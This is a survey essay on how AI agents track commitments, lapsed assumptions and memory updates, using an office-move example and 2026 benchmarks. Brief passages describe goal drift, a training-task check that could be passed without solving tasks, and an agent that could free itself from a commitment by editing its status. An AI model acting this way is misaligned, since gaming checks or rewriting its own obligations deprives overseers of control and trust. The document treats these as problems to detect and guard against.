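Yang (2026), in *Proactive AI*, credits the philosopher Michael Bratman and his colleagues with the view that plans are partial commitments, which save an agent from deciding everything again at every moment. An agent that chose supplier A as its removal firm in March can spend April on floor plans instead of comparing firms again. Plans also restrict later choices. *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation* (Creel, Menzel and Ioerger, 2007) includes among Bratman's requirements that an agent shouldn't adopt an intention that conflicts with one it already has, and that it should track whether its attempts succeed.

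But an agent also has to be able to abandon a plan. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment*, set out conditions for this in 1990, using what they called a persistent goal. Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, define it in almost the same way:

PGOAL(x, p, q) = BEL(x, ¬p) ∧ GOAL(x, ◇p) ∧ UNTIL [BEL(x, p) ∨ BEL(x, □¬p) ∨ BEL(x, ¬q)] GOAL(x, ◇p)

An agent committed to a goal p believes that p is not yet true and wants it to become true at some point. It keeps wanting this until it believes that p is true, that p will never be true, or that q, its reason for having the goal, is false. Suppose p is "supplier A is booked" and q is "the company is moving". The agent keeps trying to book supplier A until it believes that it has succeeded, that supplier A can't do the job, or that the company has called off the move. If the definition leaves out q, the agent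 is "fanatically" committed and would keep trying to book supplier A even after it believed the move was off.

*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three kinds of commitment, which differ in when the agent may give up an intention. BDI stands for belief, desire and intention. In the table, φ is what the agent intends to bring about, and "optional ◇φ" means that φ comes true in at least one possible future.

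| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Booking supplier A |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | BEL(φ): it believes it has succeeded | Keeps trying after supplier A has closed down |
| Single-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ): or it no longer believes success is possible | Stops if supplier A closes down, but not if the company calls off the move |
| Open-minded | BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ): or it no longer has the goal | Also stops if the company calls off the move |

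An agent can also combine these. Rao and Georgeff describe one that is open-minded about its ends but single-minded about its means. In the office move example, such an agent would stop if the company cancelled the move, but once it had chosen supplier A, it wouldn't look for another firm just because the price had risen to £52,000.

The definitions suit a goal like booking a supplier better than the rule about drafts. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes is not yet true, but on 3 March the agent hadn't sent suppliers anything without approval, so it was already following the rule and only had to continue. Creel and colleagues discuss a related problem with repeated actions, which they take from the computer scientist Munindar Singh. By Cohen and Levesque's definition, an agent that has just performed an action can't intend to do the same kind of action again straight away,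 because the goal of having done it is already met. Creel and colleagues solve this by tying each action to its intended outcome, so that asking for approval of a letter and of an order count as separate intentions.

A more serious difficulty is that the agent's own beliefs determine when a goal ends. Suppose the agent misreads an email and concludes that the head of operations has approved the order. By these definitions, its goal of getting her approval is over and it has done nothing wrong, though she would disagree because she never approved the order.

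### Commitments to other people

Levesque and colleagues studied what changes when two agents share a goal. In their example, driver A leads driver B until B knows his way home. If A realises that he doesn't know the way either, he has to give up the plan, but he shouldn't speed off and leave B puzzled. Under their definition of a joint commitment, an agent that privately discovers that the shared goal is impossible or already achieved acquires a new goal of making sure the other agent knows. So if supplier A pulls out, the agent on the office move has to tell the head of operations as well as delete "book supplier A" from its task list.

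Singh, in *Commitments in multiagent systems*, separates commitments from beliefs and goals. In one example, an airline sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. It is committed to every passenger, although it can't have the goal of getting all 120 on board. In another example, Bianca offers to sell Alessia a camera. Bianca is committed even if she never meant to part with it and Alessia suspects as much, and Alessia can complain if the camera doesn't arrive.

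Singh and his colleagues write a commitment as

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent)

In a commitment, a debtor owes it to a creditor to bring about a consequent if an antecedent holds. For example, an agent (the debtor) might promise the head of operations (the creditor) a comparison of quotes (the consequent) once three suppliers have replied (the antecedent).

Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh (2013), in *A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning*, describe the states such a commitment can be in. It is conditional until the third reply arrives and "detached" afterwards, so the agent now owes the comparison. Sending the comparison satisfies the commitment. If the third reply can no longer come, the commitment expires. Backing out before the third reply arrives only terminates the commitment, but backing out afterwards violates it.

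*An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) lists six operations that can change a commitment. It also includes the group in which the commitment exists, which here is the company.

| Operation | Effect | Usually performed by | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Create | Starts the commitment | Debtor | The agent promises the comparison |
| Discharge | Fulfils it | Debtor | The agent sends it |
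| Cancel | Ends it unfulfilled | Debtor, within the group's rules | The agent tells her it won't be sending one |
| Release | Frees the debtor | Creditor or group | She no longer needs it |
| Delegate | Changes the debtor | New debtor or group | A second agent takes over the work |
| Assign | Changes the creditor | Creditor, if authorised, or group | She asks the agent to send it to the finance director instead |

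Delegating a commitment doesn't necessarily free the original debtor. *Service-Oriented Computing* (Singh, 2019) presents a version of delegation in which the original debtor remains ultimately responsible. That rule is safer for an agent that hands work to other agents, because otherwise the agent could escape an obligation by passing it on.

A goal and a commitment to someone else differ most clearly in how they end. The table shows the case where all three quotes have arrived.

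| Event | The agent's own goal of making the comparison | Its commitment to the head of operations |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrongly believes it has sent the comparison | Ends | Still binds |
| The agent concludes that it can't make one | Ends | Still binds unless she releases it, and the agent should tell her |
| The agent decides that the comparison would be pointless | Ends, if the goal depended on its being useful | Still binds unless she releases it |
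| She says she no longer needs it | May continue, if the agent has another use for it | Ends |

The first row follows from Singh's requirement to judge whether a commitment has been fulfilled by what has happened in the world, unless the commitment is about someone's beliefs. An agent that keeps only a task list has nowhere to record the difference. It ticks off "send comparison", and in a later session it has no reason to check whether she received it.

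Other people also have commitments to the agent's company. Singh points out that the meaning of a price quote depends on convention. On a stock market, a quote reports the last known price, while from a merchant it can be an offer that stands for 30 days. Supplier A's quote in March was a commitment like the merchant's offer. It expired because the company didn't accept it in time, so supplier A broke no promise by asking for more in May.

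### A record of the commitment

To act on these distinctions, the system has to store more than a sentence for each commitment. Shen borrows the idea of prospective memory, or remembering to do something later, from psychology and proposes a record for each thing an agent intends to do. The record contains the intended action, its status, the conditions under which it is valid, what it depends on, where it came from, when it expires or needs review, any uncertainty about it, and its change history. A person can use this record to correct an intention before the agent acts on it.

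Shen's record has an owner for each goal but no place for the person a commitment is meant to benefit. These can be different people, as in Singh's example of a shipper who promises a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer. The merchant is the creditor, but the customer benefits. If the merchant disappears, a record that also names the customer shows who still has an interest in the delivery.

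Suppose the head of operations approved a letter of enquiry on 10 March. On 12 May, the record of her rule about drafts might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Owner | Head of operations |
| Beneficiary | The company |
| Content | Her exact words, with a link to the message of 3 March |
| Scope | Messages to outside suppliers about the office move. Orders: not confirmed |
| Conditions | The agent may send a draft once she has approved that draft. Not confirmed |
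| Expiry | No date given. Review when the move is complete |
| Status | In force |
| History | 3 March: rule created. 10 March: letter of enquiry approved |

A system with several agents would also need a field for the debtor. The debtor should be the agent responsible for the office move, whichever session or model is doing the work. Otherwise, the commitment would seem to end at every reset.

According to the entry under "Conditions", her message means that each draft needs its own approval. Meneguzzi and colleagues offer a way to represent this reading by treating a commitment as a template that can apply many times, with an identifier for each case. In their example, a customer who buys from several merchants has a separate commitment for each purchase. Similarly, the rule about drafts could create a new commitment for each draft. Her approval on 10 March would then satisfy the commitment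 for the letter but not the one for the order.

When the agent is about to order from supplier A, the harness can search for every record in force whose scope might include the order. The search returns this record, which contains no approval for the order and no confirmation of whether the rule covers orders. The agent can then ask the head of operations whether her rule covers the order to supplier A and, if so, whether she approves it. Her answer goes into the history, so she won't have to answer the first question again.

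The status field needs protection, because an agent that can change "in force" to "ended" can free itself from a commitment. Meneguzzi and colleagues derive the status from what has happened instead of storing it as a label. For instance, a commitment counts as violated if its antecedent holds and the debtor has cancelled it. If the harness did the same, the agent could end the rule about drafts only by adding an event such as a release, and someone could check whether that event took place.

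### If the head of operations leaves the company

Suppose she leaves in April without mentioning the rule. If the agent had stored the rule as a persistent goal, with "she wants to see the drafts" as the reason, it would drop the goal on learning that she had gone. That would probably be wrong, because the company may have wanted someone to check what its suppliers received, and her departure doesn't show that this has changed.

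The rule is a commitment, so it still holds after her departure, but the agent needs to know who it now owes compliance to. Singh's 1999 account helps because in it, commitments can come with roles, and a named group keeps its identity when its members change. If she made the rule as head of operations, her successor becomes the creditor, and the agent should send the order to that person for approval. If it was her personal preference, the company can assign the commitment to someone else or release the agent from it.

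The agent may not know which of these applies, and the post may be vacant. It still shouldn't choose the interpretation that lets it proceed. It should keep the record in force, note that the owner has left, and ask the company who now approves drafts. Waiting for an answer could cost money if supplier A's new price has a deadline, so the agent should raise the matter as soon as it learns that she is leaving.

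### How well agents keep to commitments

In *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?*, Ma, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested language models as narrators of interactive stories. They turned the plots of 100 films into settings, each with a list of facts and a set of commitments. Some commitments are conditions that must hold for part of the story, such as the player staying undercover until someone exposes them. Others fix the order of two events or require the story to reach a certain outcome. Another model played a character and tried to break the story with plausible actions, like accusing someone before there was enough evidence.

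After each of the narrator's responses, a model acting as auditor compared it with the facts, the commitments and the player's last action. A run ended at the first confirmed contradiction or after 100 turns, unless the narrator fulfilled every required outcome before then. These are the results for six models, with 100 runs each:

| Narrator | Average turns | Share of the plot completed | Runs with a broken commitment | Runs with a contradicted fact |
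|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 32.9 | 9.9% | 24% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 24.8 | 10.6% | 32% | 64% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.8 | 13.2% | 33% | 68% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 15.9 | 15.4% | 32% | 55% |
| Grok-4.1-Fast | 7.9 | 12.1% | 47% | 65% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 2.9 | 10.3% | 54% | 66% |

GPT-5.2 lasted longest, but only 42% of its runs got past turn 20 without a contradiction. Across all six models, 3.5% of runs reached turn 100.

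The number of turns is a poor measure on its own, because a narrator can avoid contradictions by letting little happen. DeepSeek-V3.2 completed about 1% of the plot per turn and GPT-5.2 about 0.3%. Similarly, an agent handling the office move would never break the rule about drafts if it never contacted a supplier.

Ma and colleagues ran two further tests with GPT-4o-mini, using a different auditor. In one they added HiAgent, a system that organises the model's working memory in layers. In the other they left the memory alone but replaced the hostile player with a cooperative one. The table gives the number of runs out of 100, except in the first row:

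| | Hostile player | Hostile player, with HiAgent | Cooperative player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average turns | 22.2 | 30.1 | 46.1 |
| Broken commitment | 26 | 4 | 9 |
| Contradicted fact | 60 | 59 | 56 |
| Ignored the player's action | 13 | 38 | 18 |
| Reached turn 100 | 3 | 3 | 19 |
| Fulfilled every required outcome | 2 | 0 | 0 |

HiAgent greatly reduced the number of broken commitments, which suggests that better memory helps a model keep its obligations. But the narrator ignored the player's actions almost three times as often. Ma and colleagues think this is because HiAgent compresses those actions into abstract summaries. An office agent with the same problem might remember the rule about drafts but overlook this morning's message approving one.

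The runs with a cooperative player are the better guide to office work, since few colleagues try to trick the agent. Even so, 81 of those 100 runs ended in a contradiction. Most were contradictions of fact, such as a character standing on a bridge in one scene and in a doorway in the next with no explanation. A player can also assert something false, such as having taken a key yesterday when it is still inside a locked room. Ma and colleagues suggest that models often accept such claims because agreeing seems helpful. A colleague's message that the cap is now £60,000 puts similar pressure on an agent, though the colleague may be right.

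The auditors seem reliable. Human experts reviewed 100 final results and disputed four. But the models tested are older than the best of late 2026, so the percentages may overstate how often current agents would fail. The benchmark also covers only part of the problem. A story's commitments stay fixed from start to finish, so the benchmark doesn't test whether a system can drop one. An agent in a company has to stop following a rule once its owner withdraws it.

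### Goal drift

Goal drift is a gradual move away from the goal a principal set, when nobody has decided to change it. Nijkamp and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Rauno Arike and colleagues and a 2026 study by Xinyu Jessica Wang and colleagues as finding that agents drift further as tasks get longer. Drift can look just like a legitimate change of plan. An agent told to find the cheapest mover might be comparing firms by their carbon emissions in May because it has drifted, or because the head of operations changed her priorities in April. Someone reading the agent's recent work couldn't tell which, but a goal record with a history would show whether she had made the change.

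An agent can also drift while the wording of its goal stays the same, if it starts working towards a flawed test of success. In the ten-day campaign at Salesforce, a separate session with no memory of the conversation reviewed plans before the agent committed computing time to them. It found that the automatic check for a proposed set of training tasks could be passed without solving them, and the agent's team of sessions rebuilt the set. The campaign's 30 such reviews produced seven critical findings. A reviewer that hasn't followed the work is useful because it compares the plan with the stated goal instead of with the previous plan.

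Written rules aren't always enough. In the same campaign, a worker session that was monitoring a running job ended too early and left a machine idle. The agent added a rule against this to every worker's instructions, but it happened again. The harness then got a guard that prevented workers from stopping while their jobs were running, and the problem didn't recur. In the office move, a guard could block emails to outside suppliers unless the emails had a matching approval. Singh warns against relying on forced compliance where independent parties deal with one another, because no single engineer controls them all. He accepts that it may suit a system that one engineer builds for one purpose, and a company's own agent is closer to that case.

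### Revising what an agent plans to do next

An agent on a long job also plans actions for particular times, such as sending a supplier a reminder on Monday morning. Yang gives the example of a user who mentions a job interview the next day, so the assistant schedules a good-luck message for the morning. The user then says the employer has cancelled the interview, but an ordinary timer would still send the message.

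Yang's design keeps unsent messages in a revisable queue with two kinds of entry. A "Send" entry contains a prepared text and suits short delays. A "Reconsider" entry contains only a time at which the system will decide whether to write anything, and it suits follow-ups that are hours or days away. When an entry falls due, a language model reads the latest context and must either accept the entry or change it by cancelling, replacing or rescheduling it. Fixed code then checks the model's plan and rejects the whole plan if it leaves a due entry unresolved or both accepts and changes the same entry. If the user sends a new message while the model is planning, the code discards the plan and the model starts again with that message included.

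Yang built a prototype and illustrated it with the interview conversation. The example shows how the prototype catches an outdated message, but not how often a model would judge correctly which messages are outdated.

The queue suits an agent's own intentions, because the model can drop any that no longer make sense. But if the agent has promised supplier A a reply by Friday, it shouldn't be able to cancel that reply just because the conversation has moved on. One feature of Yang's design, a user-set limit on how long the assistant stays silent, comes closer to an obligation. Once that limit has passed, and if the user's other settings allow contact, the code rejects any plan that doesn't include a message. The user can switch the limit off, but the model can't remove it by choosing silence again. A promise to a supplier could work in much the same way, with the model free to choose the wording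 of the reply but not whether to send one.

### Promises that nobody recorded

The main objection to keeping a register of commitments is that many never appear as instructions. Singh distinguishes explicit commitments from implicit ones, which people follow without stating them. His example is not pushing into the queue at a bus stop. In an office, nobody tells a new assistant not to forward one supplier's quote to a competitor. The head of operations never wrote that suppliers shouldn't know the moving date, but she sent back two drafts that mentioned it.

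The agent also makes commitments of its own, sometimes in passing. An email that ends "we'll confirm by Friday" commits the company, whether or not anyone thinks of it as a promise. Singh mocks the idea that an offer creates no liability unless software labels it a commitment. Likewise, a commitment exists whether or not it is in the register, so a missing entry doesn't show that the agent is free to act.

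One reply is to have a model read the messages in both directions and propose entries, which a person then confirms or corrects. Singh notes that implicit commitments can become explicit when people discuss them, and a proposed entry can start that discussion. After the second returned draft, the model could propose "Don't tell suppliers the moving date" and cite both drafts. The head of operations might confirm it, or explain that the date in those drafts was wrong and that she doesn't mind suppliers knowing the right one. Her answer would be useful either way, because the drafts alone fit both explanations.

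Until she answers, the entry should have the status "proposed". The agent could then withhold the date where doing so causes no problems, and ask her before sharing it with a supplier who needs it. If the agent treated every proposal as binding, it would gradually accumulate rules that nobody had made. If it ignored proposals until someone confirmed them, it might reveal the date before she replied.

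Confirmation also has drawbacks. If a model proposed 20 entries a day, people would soon approve them without reading them, and the model's guesses would look like human decisions. It would make sense to ask only about entries that could change an action with serious consequences, such as a payment or a message to an outside firm. The model will also miss some commitments. Even Wang and colleagues' extractor missed some rules that were clearly worded as lasting, and implicit commitments are harder to spot.

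Some norms are too vague for a register entry to help. "Stay on good terms with suppliers" has no condition the harness could check and no point at which the agent has fulfilled it. Listing it would do little harm, but the agent would still have to judge what it requires in each email. A register is most useful when it is clear who owns a commitment and what would breach it, as with the rule about drafts.

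## How can a system tell which assumptions have lapsed?

A system can learn that an assumption has lapsed from a stored expiry date, a later message that conflicts with it, or a fresh check. It then has to work out what else depended on that assumption. In the office move, supplier A's 30-day quote of £40,000, sent on 3 March, lapses on 2 April. By then the agent has put £40,000 in its cost forecast, chosen supplier A as the cheapest firm, and promised the staff that their furniture will arrive on 1 June, the date supplier A offered. None of these later records includes the quote's expiry date.

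In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers studied this problem for programs that reasoned with logical statements. Their methods still give the clearest account of what should happen on 2 April.

### Keeping the reasons for each belief

*Truth Maintenance Systems for Problem Solving* (Doyle, 1977) proposed that a program should record its reasons for each belief, so that it can update its beliefs when someone withdraws a hypothesis and find the assumptions on which any belief rests. Doyle published a fuller version in 1979. The term "truth maintenance" overstates what the system does, because the system tracks reasons and can't find out what is true. Doyle (1983) called "reason maintenance" a "less deceptive name".

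In the 1979 design, a belief is IN if the system has a valid reason for it and OUT if it has none. An OUT belief may still be true. A reason consists of two lists of beliefs, and it is valid when everything on the first list is IN and everything on the second is OUT. The second list lets the system hold a belief until something defeats it. For example, the agent can believe the price is £40,000 as long as "supplier A gave the quote" is IN and "the quote has expired" is OUT.

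| Belief | Reason | Before 2 April | After 2 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A quoted £40,000 on 3 March | Its email | IN | IN |
| The quote has expired | The calendar has passed 2 April | OUT | IN |
| Supplier A will do the move for £40,000 | It gave the quote, and the quote hasn't expired | IN | OUT |
| The move will cost £40,000 | Supplier A will do it for that price | IN | OUT |
| Supplier A is the cheapest firm | Supplier A will do it for £40,000, and supplier B asks £44,000 | IN | OUT |
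| The furniture will arrive on 1 June | Supplier A is the cheapest firm, so it will do the move | IN | OUT |

*Truth-Maintenance Procedure*, a slide from a university course, sets out how the system gets from one column to the next:

1. It adds the new reason, here the date, to the belief that the quote has expired.
2. It lists everything that depends on that belief, directly or indirectly, and temporarily clears the status of each item.
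3. For each item, it looks for a valid reason that doesn't lead back to the item itself. If it finds one, it marks the item IN, and otherwise OUT.
4. It passes each change on to whatever depends on that item.

The second step prevents beliefs from supporting each other in a circle. Suppose the agent kept a floor plan because supplier A was the best choice, and also counted that floor plan as a reason to choose supplier A. If the system didn't clear both beliefs, each would keep the other IN even after the price no longer held.

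The record of the quote is still accurate, because nothing that happens in April can change what supplier A wrote in March. The reason for choosing supplier A no longer holds, but the choice may still turn out to be right, for instance if the new price is £42,000. The agent no longer has grounds to believe that the furniture will arrive on 1 June, but it promised the staff that it would, and that commitment still binds it. It should tell them that the date is now uncertain.

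Doyle's system holds one set of beliefs at a time, so it has to go through the relabelling again whenever the agent wants to consider a different assumption. De Kleer (1986), in *An Assumption-Based TMS*, avoids this by labelling each belief with the sets of assumptions from which it follows. On 12 May the agent has two possible prices and two possible caps to consider. The belief "the order is within budget" gets three sets:

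- a price of £40,000 and a cap of £45,000;
- a price of £40,000 and a cap of £60,000;
- a price of £52,000 and a cap of £60,000.

Once the agent rules out the £40,000 price, only the last set remains. The agent can then tell, without deciding whether to believe the colleague, that the order is within budget only if the cap is £60,000. The drawback is that the number of possible sets doubles with each new assumption. Twenty assumptions have more than a million combinations, although a program may need only a few of them.

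In de Kleer's account, a separate problem solver draws the inferences and the truth maintenance system records them. Both designs therefore depend on complete records. If the agent never recorded that the delivery date came from supplier A's quote, the date stays IN after the quote lapses.

### Deciding what to give up

When two beliefs conflict, the agent also has to decide which one to drop. Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published a theory of this in 1985, and people refer to it by their initials, AGM. They represent an agent's beliefs as a set K that includes everything that follows from them, and define three operations:

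- **Expansion**, K + p, adds p and whatever follows from K and p together. It removes nothing.
- **Contraction**, K ÷ p, removes enough for p no longer to follow, and as little else as possible.
- **Revision**, K * p, adds p and removes whatever conflicts with it.

The Levi identity, which takes its name from the philosopher Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of the other two:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

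The agent first gives up whatever implies that p is false, and then adds p.

The lapse on 2 April calls for a contraction, meaning that the agent stops believing in the £40,000 price and has nothing to put in its place. If it does this, it can add the £52,000 price on 12 May without conflict. If it missed the expiry date, it needs a revision instead.

When new information contradicts an agent's beliefs, the agent may have to choose which belief to give up. Suppose it believes that supplier A quoted £40,000 in March and that supplier A still charges what it quoted then. If it learns that the price is now £52,000, at least one of those beliefs must be wrong. Logic doesn't determine which, and AGM theory relies on a ranking of how firmly the agent holds each belief. Here the email containing the quote should rank above the assumption that its price still applies, so an agent that edits its March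 record to read "quoted £52,000" has given up the wrong belief.

### When a fact was true and when the agent recorded it

An agent may change a record because the world has changed or because the record was always wrong. If supplier A raised its price, the March figure was right in March. If the agent misread the email and the quote was £44,000 all along, it also needs to correct the March figure and every comparison that used it.

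To distinguish these cases, a system needs both dates that Engram stores: when a fact became true and when the system recorded it. Suppose supplier A raised its price to £52,000 on 20 April and told the agent on 12 May. On 5 May the price was already £52,000, but the agent had no current price on record. The actual price helps the company check an invoice, and the agent's record helps it judge whether the agent acted sensibly on 5 May.

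The two dates also matter when news arrives late. If a colleague forwards the March quote on 14 May, £40,000 becomes the most recently recorded price, although £52,000 is the price that applies.

### Changes that people only imply

People rarely attach an expiry date to what they tell an assistant. Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, tested whether models notice when a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without mentioning it. For example, a user who cycles to work every day later mentions a broken leg. The researchers wrote 400 such scenarios and hid the two conversations among unrelated ones, with up to 150,000 tokens in total. They asked three questions about each:

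- a direct question, such as whether the user still cycles to work;
- a question that assumes the old fact, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day";
- an ordinary request, such as a commuting plan for the week.

In half the scenarios, both remarks concerned the same thing, such as where the user lives. In the other half, the model had to infer one change from another, as with the leg and the bicycle. The table gives the average for both halves:

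| System | Direct question | False assumption | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 59.0% | 3.8% | 31.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini with CUPMem | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

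Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model without a memory system, often identified a fact as out of date but still accepted it when a question assumed it was true. Some of these errors are debatable. Someone who mentions a daily bike ride months after breaking a leg may well have recovered. In another scenario, a user who lived in Portland finds a desert scorpion in a boot, and the model is supposed to conclude that the user has moved. The user could be on holiday, so asking would be safer. The models are also older than the best models of late 2026, which may do much better.

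LightMem, a memory system, had more difficulty updating old entries than finding new information. Its search found the new information for 77.5% of the direct and false-assumption questions. When that information first arrived, the old entry was among LightMem's three closest matches in 60.5% of cases, but the system marked only 3.3% of those entries as needing an update.

CUPMem, the researchers' own prototype, checks for lapsed assumptions in a separate step. When new information arrives, a model decides whether to keep each related entry, mark it as out of date, replace it, or record that the current state is unknown. The search also covers areas that the change might affect, so if the user breaks a leg, it checks entries about their commute. CUPMem raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%, but the model still scored only 37.5% on ordinary requests.

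### When memory updates but behaviour does not

An agent can therefore have the right information in memory and still act on old information. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) found the same in agents that use tools. In 55 hard episodes, the search had returned the latest value, but the agents acted on it in only 30.

Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, tried to solve this by checking the agent's draft before the user sees it. An obvious way to do this is to list the draft's claims and compare them with memory. With GPT-5.5 as the checker, this method found the outdated belief in 88% of answers to direct questions but only 38% of answers to ordinary requests. It can miss a belief that the draft depends on but doesn't state, such as when a list of weekend ideas depends on the user living in Seattle.

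Sun and He therefore start from memory. Their system lists what has changed about the user and checks the draft against each change. A model proposes the changes and must quote an old and a new statement for each one. Fixed code then confirms that both quotations come from memory and that the second is more recent.

On the STALE questions, unaudited answers scored 39.5%. An earlier version of the audit raised this to 68.6%, and the new version to 73.6%. A control with the same evidence and number of model calls, but without the step of proposing and verifying changes, scored 69.2%. So most of the improvement came from auditing the draft at all, and about four points from the new step.

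The code can confirm that a statement is newer than another, but not that it replaces the older one. In tests, it accepted all 290 cases in which the newer statement didn't replace the older one. In the office move, it might accept a May email about storage charges as an update to the price of the move.

The audit also asked too many questions. When nothing had changed, it still rewrote 80% of answers, mostly by asking users to confirm something, and the judges rated 56% to 94% of these rewrites unnecessary. A version that rewrote an answer only when it found an outdated belief changed 3% of these answers and still scored 72.3%, so it would suit an office better. But on a harder set of 120 scenarios, the audit didn't improve accuracy.

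### Old facts next to new ones

Keeping an outdated fact in the context can cause errors even when the current one is there too. Murshed (2026) studied this in *StaleBench* with 892 real facts that changed between 2010 and 2020, such as which team a cyclist rides for, and used 468 of them for the final test. Ordinary similarity search can't tell old versions from new ones, and it returned an outdated fact first for 53% of the questions.

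Murshed then compared two policies that returned the same statement in first place for every one of the 468 questions. One policy had kept the old versions, which appeared further down among the five results. The other had overwritten them. The table shows how often a model answered correctly from these results:

| Model | Old versions kept, no dates | Old versions overwritten, no dates | Old versions kept, years shown | Old versions overwritten, years shown |
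|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B | 32.7% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GLM-4.6 | 68.4% | 97.9% | 95.7% | 97.2% |

Without dates, the policies were 65.6 points apart with one model and 29.5 with the other, although they would have scored the same on a test of only the top result. Showing the year nearly closed the gap. This is the better remedy for a company that needs its history because it doesn't delete anything, but it requires correct dates, which StaleBench supplied.

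A system can also keep the history but leave it out of answers about the present. *What Should an Agent Forget?* (2026) reports that this improved results by 11 to 26 percentage points on a test of changing facts. But the search has to separate current facts from old ones. In Murshed's tests, Graphiti correctly marked 157 of 179 replaced facts as no longer valid, but its default search didn't use the marks. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 89.3% when the search put valid facts first.

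Overwriting is riskier because the system must recognise that two statements concern the same fact. A common method treats two statements as the same if they are similar enough. It returned the current fact first for 85.9% of questions when every statement used the full name, but for 51.3% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard". The same problem arises in an office when one email mentions "supplier A's quote" and the next "the removals price".

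Another method, ERASE, has a model edit or delete stored facts when new ones arrive. With a smaller model, it deleted some facts unrelated to the new statement, and the search then found no version of 13.3% of facts. *When Should LLM Agents Forget?* (2026) found that dropping a current fact does substantially more damage than keeping an outdated one. An agent that isn't sure whether a record has lapsed should therefore keep it and mark it as doubtful.

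### When the latest value is wrong

The simplest way to handle conflicting records is to use the most recent one. Reddy and Challaram (2026), in *Reliable Post-Retrieval Assembly for Agent Memory*, tested this rule on numbered facts in which a higher number means a newer fact. GPT-4o-mini got 67.2% right when it answered directly from the search results. When it first listed every matching statement, accuracy rose to 76.0% if the model then picked from the list and 78.0% if code picked the highest number, so most of the gain came from making the list.

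Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, show how hard the choice can be without that step. They gave two models four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers replace lower ones. With the current fact and three unrelated statements, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the outdated fact replaced one of the unrelated statements, Qwen2.5 7B's accuracy fell to 44.6% and Qwen3 14B's to 87.8%. The test may exaggerate the problem, because many of the outdated facts were true in the real world and the newer ones were invented. One question required the models to accept that Thomas Kyd wrote *The Marriage of Figaro*, whereas a model has no comparable reason to prefer £40,000 to £52,000.

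A latest-value rule also needs dates it can trust. In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested four sizes of the Qwen3 model on tasks such as booking a room. An official calendar gave Room B, while an outdated note in memory gave Room A. The researchers then made the note look more and more current, for example by giving it a later date than the calendar entry. These are the percentages of cases in which the models followed the note:

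| Model size (parameters) | Plain outdated note | Note made to look most current |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 100% |

The larger models resisted the plain note but did worst with the misleading one. They were better at reading dates, so a wrong date may have misled them more. Adding the source and date to each item raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 41% to 95%, and removing the outdated item in advance raised it to 100%. All four models are very small by current standards, so the trend may not hold for the leading ones.

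When the models had no calendar, they followed the outdated note in 92% to 100% of cases. They had to choose one of three options and could not check the note, so it was the best information they had, though Hu and Ramachandran regard following it as too much trust in memory. An agent that can check does not have to rely on the note alone.

Sometimes there is no reason to trust one of two conflicting reports over the other. Two colleagues might give different dates for a move on the same afternoon. A store that keeps only the latest report would present one of these dates as settled. *MoM* (2026) describes a memory system that records both as contested until something settles which is right. In 140 tests, once a later check had settled the matter, the system answered correctly 97.9% of the time, compared with 57.1% for a store that kept all the reports. Until then, the agent has to ask someone.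 *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (2026) finds that, in such conflicts, current models are weakest at asking for clarification.

### When memory is worse than none

Outdated memories, like repeatedly rewritten ones, can leave an agent worse off than having no memory. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) simulated an agent that learns which tool works for a task, then changed which tool worked without telling it. After the change, an agent that kept every memory succeeded in 21.0% of tasks, compared with 30.9% for one without memory. Zhou and colleagues' method, which withdraws memories that new evidence contradicts, reached 95.0%.

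These figures describe a fixed program, not a language model, and cover only the phase in which the right tool had changed completely. Keeping every memory worked well while the facts were stable.

A latest-value rule also scored 21.0%, because in this test it stored a new value only after a success. The agent kept trying the old tool and failing, so the rule never replaced the old value. TEPA counts failures as evidence too. It can withdraw a memory once it has at least three results for the same kind of task and fewer than 34% of the recent ones support the memory. Waiting for several results suits a tool that sometimes fails by chance, but it would be too slow for the office move, where one email from supplier A is enough to establish a new price.

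### Following a change to its consequences

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PACMI*, apply Doyle's idea to the memory of a language-model agent. Their system stores memories as a graph with links that show what supports what. When new evidence replaces a memory, the system follows the links and gives each affected record one of four statuses:

| Status | Meaning | After supplier A's new price arrives |
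|---|---|---|
| Active | The agent can rely on it | Supplier B's quote, if still valid |
| Needs verification | Something that supported it has changed | The cost forecast |
| Historical only | The agent keeps it for questions about the past | The decision to use supplier A |
| Superseded | A newer record has replaced it | The £40,000 price |

The type of link determines the status. A conclusion that relied on the old fact needs verification, and a decision that used the conclusion becomes historical. This rule works for the choice of supplier, but not for the promise of furniture on 1 June. If the agent treated the promise as history, nobody would tell the staff that the date was in doubt.

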